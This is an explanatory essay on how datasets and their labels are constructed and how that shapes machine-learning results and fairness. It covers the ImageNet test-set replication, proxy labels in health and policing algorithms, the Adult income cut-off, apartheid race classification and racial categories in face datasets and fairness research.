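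Later users of a dataset depend on what its makers wrote down. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, examined 114 publications about 113 computer-vision datasets. They took 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations each and sampled another 100 from a list of nearly 500, then recorded 95 features of each. On average, 41% of a paper's paragraphs were about the dataset, but most papers were either almost entirely about the data or hardly about it at all. Of the 114 publications, 97 also presented a new algorithm.

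Human annotators worked on 63 of the datasets. In 40 cases the papers said something about who the annotators were, in five they gave demographics, and in four they mentioned whether the annotators were paid. The papers mentioned an ethics review for five of the 100 datasets with human subjects. Of the 69 web addresses printed in the papers, 46 still worked.

Some dataset makers called their data "unbiased", but they did not all mean the same thing. PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, used the word because no vision researcher had taken or picked the pictures. VAIS, a collection of ship images, avoided photographs from the web because people tend to upload attractive ones. Both uses can be right because they refer to different sources of bias, researchers' habits in the first case and photographers' in the second.

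Scheuerman and colleagues, who all worked at Google at the time, conclude from the papers' wording and omissions that the field values efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over openness about one's own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. This conclusion is less certain than the counts, because a team may have paid its annotators well and not thought to say so, and they accept that computer-vision researchers might describe their values differently. Papers may also leave out limitations because, according to one of Orr and Crawford's interviewees, reviewers copy the ones a paper admits into their reviews as grounds for rejecting it.

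### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. Their example is an experiment from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark for object-recognition programs. Recht and colleagues tried to make a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

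The researchers collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, with roughly the same upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given kind of object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it was its "selection frequency". The researchers mixed some original ImageNet pictures into the grids so they could choose new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. They also removed wrong labels by hand.

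All the models did worse on the 10,000 new pictures, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 60% would score about 46%. The old benchmark overstated how often a model would be right on new pictures, but it was still a good way to tell which of two models was better.

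To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates on all the pictures that each procedure could have produced. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The last part is the effect of luck in drawing the new sample, which is unlikely to exceed one percentage point with 10,000 pictures. The first part comes from researchers tuning their models to the old test set for years. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, though they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. But they thought the drop more likely came from the middle part, a difference in the kinds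 of pictures produced by two procedures that were meant to be identical.

They then made three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only the rule for choosing among them.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
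| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, but average accuracy still differed by about 14 points between the first rule and the last. That is roughly the gap between the worst and the best of the neural networks they tested that came after AlexNet, the model that made such networks popular in 2012.

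Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found that a statistical artefact of the replication explained much of the fall on the matched set. Ten votes measure a picture's selection frequency only roughly. A picture that 60% of all workers would select has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more votes out of ten. If the Flickr pool held more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, then more of the new pictures with high scores got those scores by chance. The new set would look as clear as the old one but be harder.

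This correction affects the claim that the new test set matched the old one. It does not remove the 14-point difference between the three sets, because the models did get those scores. It also fits the modest version of the claim about data better than the strong one, because the matching could rest on a wrong estimate of how often people in general would select a picture.

### Does construction make a ground truth subjective?

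Högberg and colleagues propose the term "situated reliability" to mean that a ground truth, and a model that has learned from it, is reliable in a particular context and not in general. This reliability can't be calculated as a number. In practice, dataset makers would state the conditions under which their labels hold, and users would check whether those conditions match their own.

Högberg and colleagues then answer several objections, including one that ground truths are simply the best representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but some choices represent the facts worse than others. The undocumented MRI processing was a worse choice than leaving the scans alone, at least for anyone who wanted to use the model on new patients. Högberg and colleagues also call ground-truthing "contingent, and therefore subjective".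 "Subjective" is too strong, as it was in boyd and Crawford's remark about data cleaning. MNIST's makers had a good reason to shrink the images, because their computers were limited.

Even experts can be wrong or inconsistent when they label data. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree with one another, and that the same radiologist may judge a scan differently on another day. But whether a tumour is malignant does not depend on what a radiologist says, and a biopsy can often establish it. Saliency labels are different because they are supposed to record people's reactions. When those reactions differ, there may be no further fact that would show who was right.

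Högberg and colleagues accept that more data, or more varied data, might improve a model, but they say that building a dataset would still involve choices. Users don't always need to eliminate those choices, though. If a model does well on several datasets that different people built in different ways, it matters less which of those datasets was used to test it.

The last objection is that this documenting and comparing is too much work. Högberg and colleagues answer that the work is necessary and that overestimating a model also causes problems. Their answer is persuasive for high-stakes uses such as medicine, but less so for small projects like the IKEA one, since a team that lacks the resources to balance one dataset is unlikely to build three.

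### From sensitivity to unfairness

A program's results can change with the dataset without being unfair to anyone. Recht and colleagues measured accuracy over all the pictures and did not compare groups of people, and the Mars images have no people in them. A program that gets worse by the same amount for everybody does not treat one group differently from another. But overall accuracy can also hide a difference between groups. If a group supplies 5% of the test cases and accuracy for that group alone falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only one point.

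Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, uses "bias" to mean the reference points that a ground truth supplies, which define what a model has to learn. He does not treat these biases as bad in themselves. Every labelled dataset has biases in this sense, so saying that a dataset has them is not a criticism of it. A critic has to say who is worse off and compared with what.

The C4 filter comes closer to unfairness than the other cases, because it removed more of some groups' writing than of others'. Men are overrepresented in the IKEA dataset, but Orr and Crawford do not report whether models trained on it are worse at recognising what women do. To find out, someone could train one model on the full set of recordings and another on a balanced set of the same size, and compare their errors for men and for women.

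## Can accurate records still give biased predictions?

Comparing a model's errors for men and women works only if the labels are right for both. That is a fair assumption when a label records that someone picked up a table leg. It is less safe when the label is an arrest, a hospital bill or a diagnosis, because people treat these records as signs of something else, such as crime or illness. Even if every entry is correct, the records may miss more crime or illness in one group than in another.

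### What one wants to know and what the records contain

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms researchers have found in algorithms come from this kind of mismatch. They borrow the social science term "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's social position. People have to infer a construct from a proxy, a quantity they can record. Here, Y is what one wants to know, R is what somebody recorded, and A is the group a person belongs to.

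One of their examples comes from Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling month. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Both payments were real and correctly dated, but the system mistakenly treated their sum as a monthly wage.

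Some measurement errors do little harm. If many people measure someone's height with a good ruler, their mistakes tend to cancel out. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The error therefore depends on the group, and collecting more profiles will not remove it.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what its users think it measures. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each with a question to answer. The examples here are theirs.

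| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | If income measures social position, a chief executive ranks above a barista, as one would expect. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out crimes without an arrest and include false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews got a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness. |
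| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | A measure of social position should not match gender perfectly. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into it nowhere? | Patients with equal predicted costs should be about equally healthy. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already have reason to believe? | People of lower social position should tend to have worse health. |
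| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test. |

They add that construct validity "is always a matter of degree", so a proxy can do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

These questions make it much easier to test the claim that people construct data. Once we have named Y and R, we can make the more specific claim that R misses more of Y in one group than in another, and that claim can be false. If patients with the same recorded value are equally ill in both groups, the proxy has passed that check, however many choices went into it. The check assumes that who is ill is a fact independent of the records. The modest version of the claim about data is compatible with this, but on the strong version there would be no gap between illness and the records to look for.

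### Two groups of patients

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 300 who are ill. Doctors have diagnosed 270 of the ill patients in Group 1 and 180 in Group 2, with no false diagnoses. A model then learns to predict every diagnosis correctly.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill (Y = 1) | 300 | 300 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis (R = 1) | 270 | 180 |
| Model's errors, scored against the records | 0 | 0 |
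| Ill patients whom the model misses | 30 | 120 |
| Share of ill patients whom the model finds | 90% | 60% |

Testing the model against the records shows error rates of zero in both groups. Yet the model misses four times as many ill people in Group 2 as in Group 1. The records also make the illness look more common in Group 1 (27%) than in Group 2 (18%), when it is equally common in both.

The general result follows directly. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction. If the model reproduces the records, then $\hat{Y} = R$ for every patient, and so for any group $a$

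$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$$

In each group, the model finds the same share of ill people as the doctors who made the records did. Adding a million more patients diagnosed by the same doctors would leave the rates at 90% and 60%. Balancing the sample would not help either, since the two groups are already the same size. If the doctors had missed 30 people in each group, the records would still be incomplete, but the model would find 90% of the ill people in both. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly treats measurement bias as inevitable, and as especially concerning for discrimination when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group.

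Real models seldom reproduce their labels exactly, and this can help the group with worse records. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment with medical images in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. The damage depended on how easily a model could tell a patient's group from the image. This was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Below an AUC of 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above it, the group with missing diagnoses lost more accuracy.

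A model that cannot tell the groups apart learns what the illness looks like from the well-diagnosed group and applies this to everyone. It can reproduce the gap in the records only if it can distinguish the people whom doctors tended to miss. Removing group membership from the model's inputs does not always prevent this, because other inputs may carry the same information.

### Health costs and health needs

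A commercial health algorithm in the United States showed such a gap although it did not use race. Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people there each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could measure the gap because they had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health.

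The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The programme automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, doctors received extra information and decided whether to enrol them.

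The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients, and their blood pressure and blood tests also indicated more severe disease. Accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were because they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

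Their best-known figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. With that gap in health removed, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In a separate experiment, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label.

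| What the model learned to predict | Black share of patients above the 97th percentile | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked highest-risk, but made it worse at finding the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money would have some reason to prefer a model that predicts cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable. Doctors could overrule the algorithm, but they corrected little of the gap. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital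 had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The patients and the inputs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

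A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis for the same illness, the true gap is larger than the study found. The study also relies on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on the ethics of health data, doubts that measurement theory would have caught the problem, because a conventional check of construct validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is probably true if the construct is use of care. But if the construct is need for care, cost fails on predictive validity, since patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

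### Crime and recorded crime

A better measure of Y is much harder to find for crime. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined whether police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, reflected where people used drugs. No complete record of local drug use existed, so they combined a national health survey, in which people report their own drug use, with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas.

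Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company selling crime-prediction software. For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked places for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. The bias did not reverse as it did in Rambachan and Roth's example, because the model treated unrecorded crimes as if they had not happened.

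They also simulated what might happen if patrols find more crime wherever they go. Each time the algorithm sent officers somewhere, the simulation added 20% to the crimes recorded there and fed the result back into the data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what such feedback would do but not how strong it is in real police work.

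Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not match where the crimes take place. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The estimate could still be far off, but only a very large error would explain the difference in arrests. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum answered that drug crime was the useful test case because police records can be compared with health surveys. The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions, so it is evidence of what a published algorithm does with these records, not of what happened to people in Oakland.

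Adding information to a model that predicts arrests can make it worse at identifying who is likely to commit crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But the same person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained to predict arrests will raise their score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower it.

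They prove a general version of this. With the other inputs held fixed, an input may rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome, or the reverse. Under a fairly mild assumption about the model's form, leaving out such an input improves predictions of the true outcome. They then test this on a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted cost from all 150 inputs, and another used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients.

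### A correct income and a cut-off

Records can measure the right thing correctly and still give a misleading test if they are turned into labels using an odd cutoff. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the history of Adult, a dataset that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used. It comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and describes 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year.

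In 1994, 76% of all people earned less than that, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A rule that answered "no" for everybody would therefore have been right for about 89% of women. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. It seemed to work best for the groups that such models often serve worst, largely because so few of their members earned more than that amount.

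To test how much the results depended on the income cut-off, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with everyone's exact income and tried cut-offs between $6,000 and $70,000. The differences between groups changed a great deal, and so did the accuracy lost by removing them. Making a model answer "yes" at equal rates for different groups reduced its accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income, than with one near $50,000. Researchers who tested their methods only on the usual version, with its $50,000 cut-off, could easily have concluded that making a model fair barely reduces its accuracy.

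### What if nobody can observe the true quantity?

The patient example assumes that each group contains 300 ill people, but a hospital would know only that doctors had diagnosed 270 people in Group 1 and 180 in Group 2. If Group 2 had 200 ill people instead, the doctors would have diagnosed 90% of the ill people in both groups, and the records would look the same. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because one cannot calculate $P(R=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$ without knowing Y, and Jacobs and Wallach are mainly concerned with things that nobody can observe.

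How serious the problem is depends on why the true outcome is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates quantities that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are just difficult to measure, such as detailed health needs. For the latter, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome in a small part of the population. That sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to test one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on the choice between cost and illness as the label. They report that it could identify the less biased label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

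When nobody can measure Y even in a small sample, researchers can still work out how much their conclusion depends on their assumptions. If Group 1 has 300 ill people, doctors miss a larger share in Group 2 whenever it has more than 200. A hospital might have good reason to believe that Group 2 has more than 200 without knowing the exact number. Sometimes the conclusion changes with the assumption. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated crime for 25,918 people with felony arrests, leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, but made them worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

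Statistical correction can partly make up for what the records miss. In one scenario simulated in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), an underserved group had 33% more cases than predicted by a model fitted to the uncorrected records. Correction reduced the excess to 20%, and a model fitted to perfect diagnoses removed it. All three models had an AUC of 0.71, so a developer who checked only this common measure would not have noticed the difference.

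Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that does not require Y. It checks whether a score predicts acceptable proxies for Y better than it predicts a variable it should not, such as race. The test first adjusts the score separately for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors person by person. A pass is evidence that the score is not mainly tracking that variable, but a failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

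Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. For 91% of the students, it predicted race better than it predicted grades or success in the bar exam. A version trained to hide race also failed.

The race result needs careful interpretation because 93% of the students were white. Someone who knew nothing about individual students could give each a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Under the cross-entropy penalty that the comment filter used, their average penalty would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race looks easier to predict because most students are white, and Coston's adjustment does not remove this advantage. The original model does seem to have learned information about race, since its AUC was 0.89 for race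 and only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC does not depend on how common each outcome is. But the failure of the version that hides race is weaker evidence, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.16 with first-year grades.

COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, also did not pass the test. It did not predict re-arrest detectably better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. It narrowly missed passing the comparison with race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a pass would not have solved the problem seen in Oakland because, as Coston points out, a score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even when re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

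Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about labels that come from judgments instead of official records. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each annotator's label as a measurement that depends on the annotator and the setting as well as the thing being labelled. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output.

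*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what to predict, found that they use the data they have and adjust the target until it seems close enough to what they want. They weigh validity against accuracy, simplicity and the resources a project needs, and they often admit that the result is imperfect. Cost is a convenient target because insurance claims already include it, while better measures of health take more work to find. A team whose model predicts cost accurately has little reason to look for them.

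## What happens when a dataset sorts people by race or gender?

The study of health costs could compare Black and white patients because the hospital's records gave each patient's race. Researchers use comparisons like this to look for errors in other parts of the data, such as costs or diagnoses, and take the group label, A, as given. But somebody had to decide which groups to list and which group to put each person in.

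### Race classification under apartheid

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe how South Africa's apartheid government, which came to power in 1948, tried to give every person exactly one official race. Under two laws passed in 1950, people's race determined where they could live and work. The main groups were Europeans, Asiatics, "natives" and "coloureds", the government's term for people of mixed descent. Officials took the first classifications from the 1951 census returns, and anyone who objected had thirty days to appeal.

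At first the board that heard appeals judged people by appearance and "general acceptance", meaning how other people treated them. It did not use descent, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some black African ancestry. Officials examined hair, cheekbones and earlobes, took statements from neighbours and employers, and asked people whether they slept on the floor or in a bed. In the "pencil test", the police stuck a pencil in a person's hair. If it stayed there when the person bent down, the hair was too thick for them to count as coloured.

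Bowker and Star see two kinds of classification here. An Aristotelian category has a definition that each thing either meets or doesn't. A prototypical category works by resemblance to a typical example, which is why a robin seems more of a bird than a penguin does. The law required Aristotelian categories, but officials mostly used prototypical ones, and they could switch between the two when it suited them. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, officially became white because his white neighbours in Durban swore they accepted him as white. The government then changed the law so that anyone who claimed a certain descent would be classified by it.

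By May 1956 officials had ruled on 18,469 disputed cases, classifying 1,182 people as white, 9,642 as coloured and 7,645 as Bantu, the official word for black Africans. Appeals took fourteen months on average. While a family appealed for white status, their child could not go to a white school, and going to a coloured school could count as evidence that the child was coloured.

Sandra Laing grew up with white parents and attended an all-white boarding school. When she was ten, the school expelled her because of how she looked, and officials reclassified her as coloured. She could then legally live with her parents only if they registered her as a servant. After two years of appeals she was officially white again, but white parents still did not want her in school with their children. As an adult she lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could legally live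 together. Bowker and Star call this "torque", the twisting of a life when an official classification does not fit a person's history, relationships or whereabouts.

Bowker and Star acknowledge that apartheid was an extreme case, and they do not object to classification as such. They write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". The South African categories had no sound basis in biology, but you could still learn from a record of someone's official race how the state would treat that person.

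### How people respond to their category

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the phrase "making up people" for the way classifications help to create the kinds of people they describe. Unlike minerals, people often know how others have classified them and may behave differently as a result, so the category then has to describe people it has already influenced. In Cape Town, thousands of coloured people tried to pass as white by switching from Afrikaans to English and joining white churches and associations. The board could later treat those memberships as evidence of general acceptance.

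People's answers to survey questions about race can change too. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, cite US research showing that people whose income rose were more likely to give a "lighter" race than before, while people who lost their jobs or went to prison were more likely to give a "darker" one. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, cite a similar finding from Hungary, where people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma if they were in economic hardship.

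A survey can mismeasure discrimination if some people change how they identify their race after an arrest. Suppose 1,000 people identify as Black and 1,000 as white, and the police arrest 100 from each group. If 20 of the arrested white people later identify as Black, a survey will find 120 arrests among 1,020 Black people (11.8%) and 80 among 980 white people (8.2%), even though the police arrested 10% of each group.

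### Do face datasets agree about race?

Many datasets of faces come with race labels, which annotators usually assign by looking at a photograph. This resembles the board's test of appearance, though far less depends on any one judgment. In 2020, Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed how face databases define race and gender. Khan and Fu draw on that survey in *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), where they report that dataset makers use many different racial schemes and define the categories loosely or not at all. One scheme they mention put people with ancestors in Sub-Saharan Africa, India and Bhutan in the same group.

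Gender labels raise the same problem. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, a social app for women that used face analysis to decide whether someone was a woman and could join. A camera can record the shape of a face, but whether that shape makes someone a woman depends on a definition chosen by the app's creators. *Facing Identity* also cites research on people to whom a computer assigned a gender other than their own, which could cause them distress. Bowker and Star's word "torque" would also fit here.

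Khan and Fu tested whether face datasets assign race labels consistently with one another. They used four datasets from fairness research that share the same categories: Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. For each dataset they trained a classifier, a program that predicts the race label from the face, assuming it would learn whatever rules the annotators had followed. They then ran every classifier on all four datasets.

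| Training dataset | Accuracy on faces from the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90% | 72% |
| FairFace | 86% | 81% |
| LAOFIW | 81% | 77% |
| RFW | 93% | 81% |

A random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so the datasets have a lot in common. But the classifiers' disagreements were also consistent. Two of the datasets include several photographs of each person, and the classifiers disagreed about some people's race in picture after picture.

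To find out why, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. In most cases these three agreed more than the four original classifiers did, although each had only a third as many faces to learn from. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets follow conflicting rules for assigning race. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because three parts of one dataset also contain the same kinds of photographs. Classifiers trained on them might agree more for that reason, even if the annotators of all four datasets had followed identical rules.

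Khan and Fu also collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region the categories are supposed to cover. They scored how closely the four classifiers agreed, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
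| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Khan and Fu think the datasets encode stereotypes. The four datasets agreed more about Black faces than about any other category, and Khan and Fu suspect this is because all four include a narrow range of Black people. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so datasets that rely on American photographs may include few East Africans. The samples were small, at 27 to 49 faces per group, but the differences are large.

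A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of Black and white faces and still leave out most of the variety among Black faces. A face-recognition program could then pass a fairness test on that dataset but do badly on Ethiopian faces. Khan and Fu did not check whether this happens, since they tested only programs that predict race.

### Racial categories in research on fairness

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms have to choose racial categories too. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that mentioned race and appeared between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on the subject. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white. No paper used the exact categories of the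 US census.

Only nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some researchers kept the categories their data came with, such as those of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. Others used two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. One team had no data on race or any other sensitive characteristic, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset instead.

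Three of the 24 papers reported how they had classified multiracial people, and each did it differently. One had a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. Suppose a program wrongly flags 30 of 100 Black people, 10 of 100 white people and 4 of 20 people who are both. If the researchers leave out the last group, the gap between the error rates is 20 percentage points. If they count those people as Black, it is 18.3 points, and if they count them in both groups, it is 16.7. In this example, the gap is substantial whichever of the three methods they use.

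Abdu and colleagues do not claim that their results hold beyond these papers, which come from the conference's first three years. One person did all the coding. An unexplained choice may also have been a good one. Dividing people into Black and white, for example, makes some sense in the United States, given its history of slavery and segregation. But without an explanation, readers can't tell whether researchers chose a scheme because it suited the question or because it was convenient.

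The same uncertainty affects the best-known dispute in the field, over whether the COMPAS risk score is biased against Black defendants. ProPublica journalists started the dispute, using records from a Florida sheriff's office to identify defendants' race. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people.

### Race as several different things

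Most formal definitions of fairness compare a statistic across groups. Under "demographic parity", for example, a program should give a positive prediction equally often in each:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The formula works the same way whatever A stands for. Hanna and colleagues object that this makes race look like a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a relationship between groups that laws and institutions created. Following the sociologist Wendy Roth, they also argue that "race" covers several things that researchers should measure separately.

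| Meaning of "race" | Usual measurement | Examples of what it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The group a person identifies with | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| The box a person ticks | A question with fixed answers | Population change, rates of disease |
| What other people take a person to be | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation |
| What a person thinks others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
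| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair and other features | Discrimination, health care |

The race a person reports on a form can differ from the race other people perceive. If a landlord turns away anyone whose name or accent sounds Black, a study that relies on self-reported race will put some of the people he turned away in the wrong group and may underestimate the discrimination. Hanna and colleagues approve of the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis programs for grouping people by skin type, because a program given only a photograph can respond only to appearance. But they warn against treating skin type as race.

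Researchers can choose between measures partly by testing them. Hanna and colleagues cite a study that compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. People had constructed all five, but self-identification with five categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health.

Hanna and colleagues also object that fairness formulas treat groups as interchangeable, although the groups have never had equal power. This is a good reason not to assume that equal statistics make a system just, but it doesn't justify abandoning the statistics. Hanna and colleagues recommend reporting a program's results separately for each group.

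### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

Benthall and Haynes, a data scientist and a sociologist, think that if system designers ignore race, their systems will learn and reproduce society's racial inequality, but that using racial labels to correct for it strengthens categories that exist to rank people. Benthall and Haynes therefore propose to look for segregation directly.

The usual measure of segregation between neighbourhoods is the dissimilarity index:

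$$D = \frac{|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2| + \dots}{2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the city's white residents who live in the first neighbourhood, $q_1$ is the share of its Black residents who live there, and so on for the other neighbourhoods. If a city has two neighbourhoods, and 80% of white residents live in one while 80% of Black residents live in the other, then $D$ is 0.6. It would be 0 if both groups were spread in the same way and 1 if they were completely separate. To calculate $D$, someone must first label everyone as Black or white.

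Benthall and Haynes would start instead with facts about each person's appearance, social class and national origin. They would add these up for each neighbourhood and use principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the combination of features that varies most between them. Each person would get a score on that combination, and a cut-off would divide people into two groups. A designer could then use these groups as A in any fairness formula. The same method could find groups in a social network, using pairs of connected people in place of neighbourhoods.

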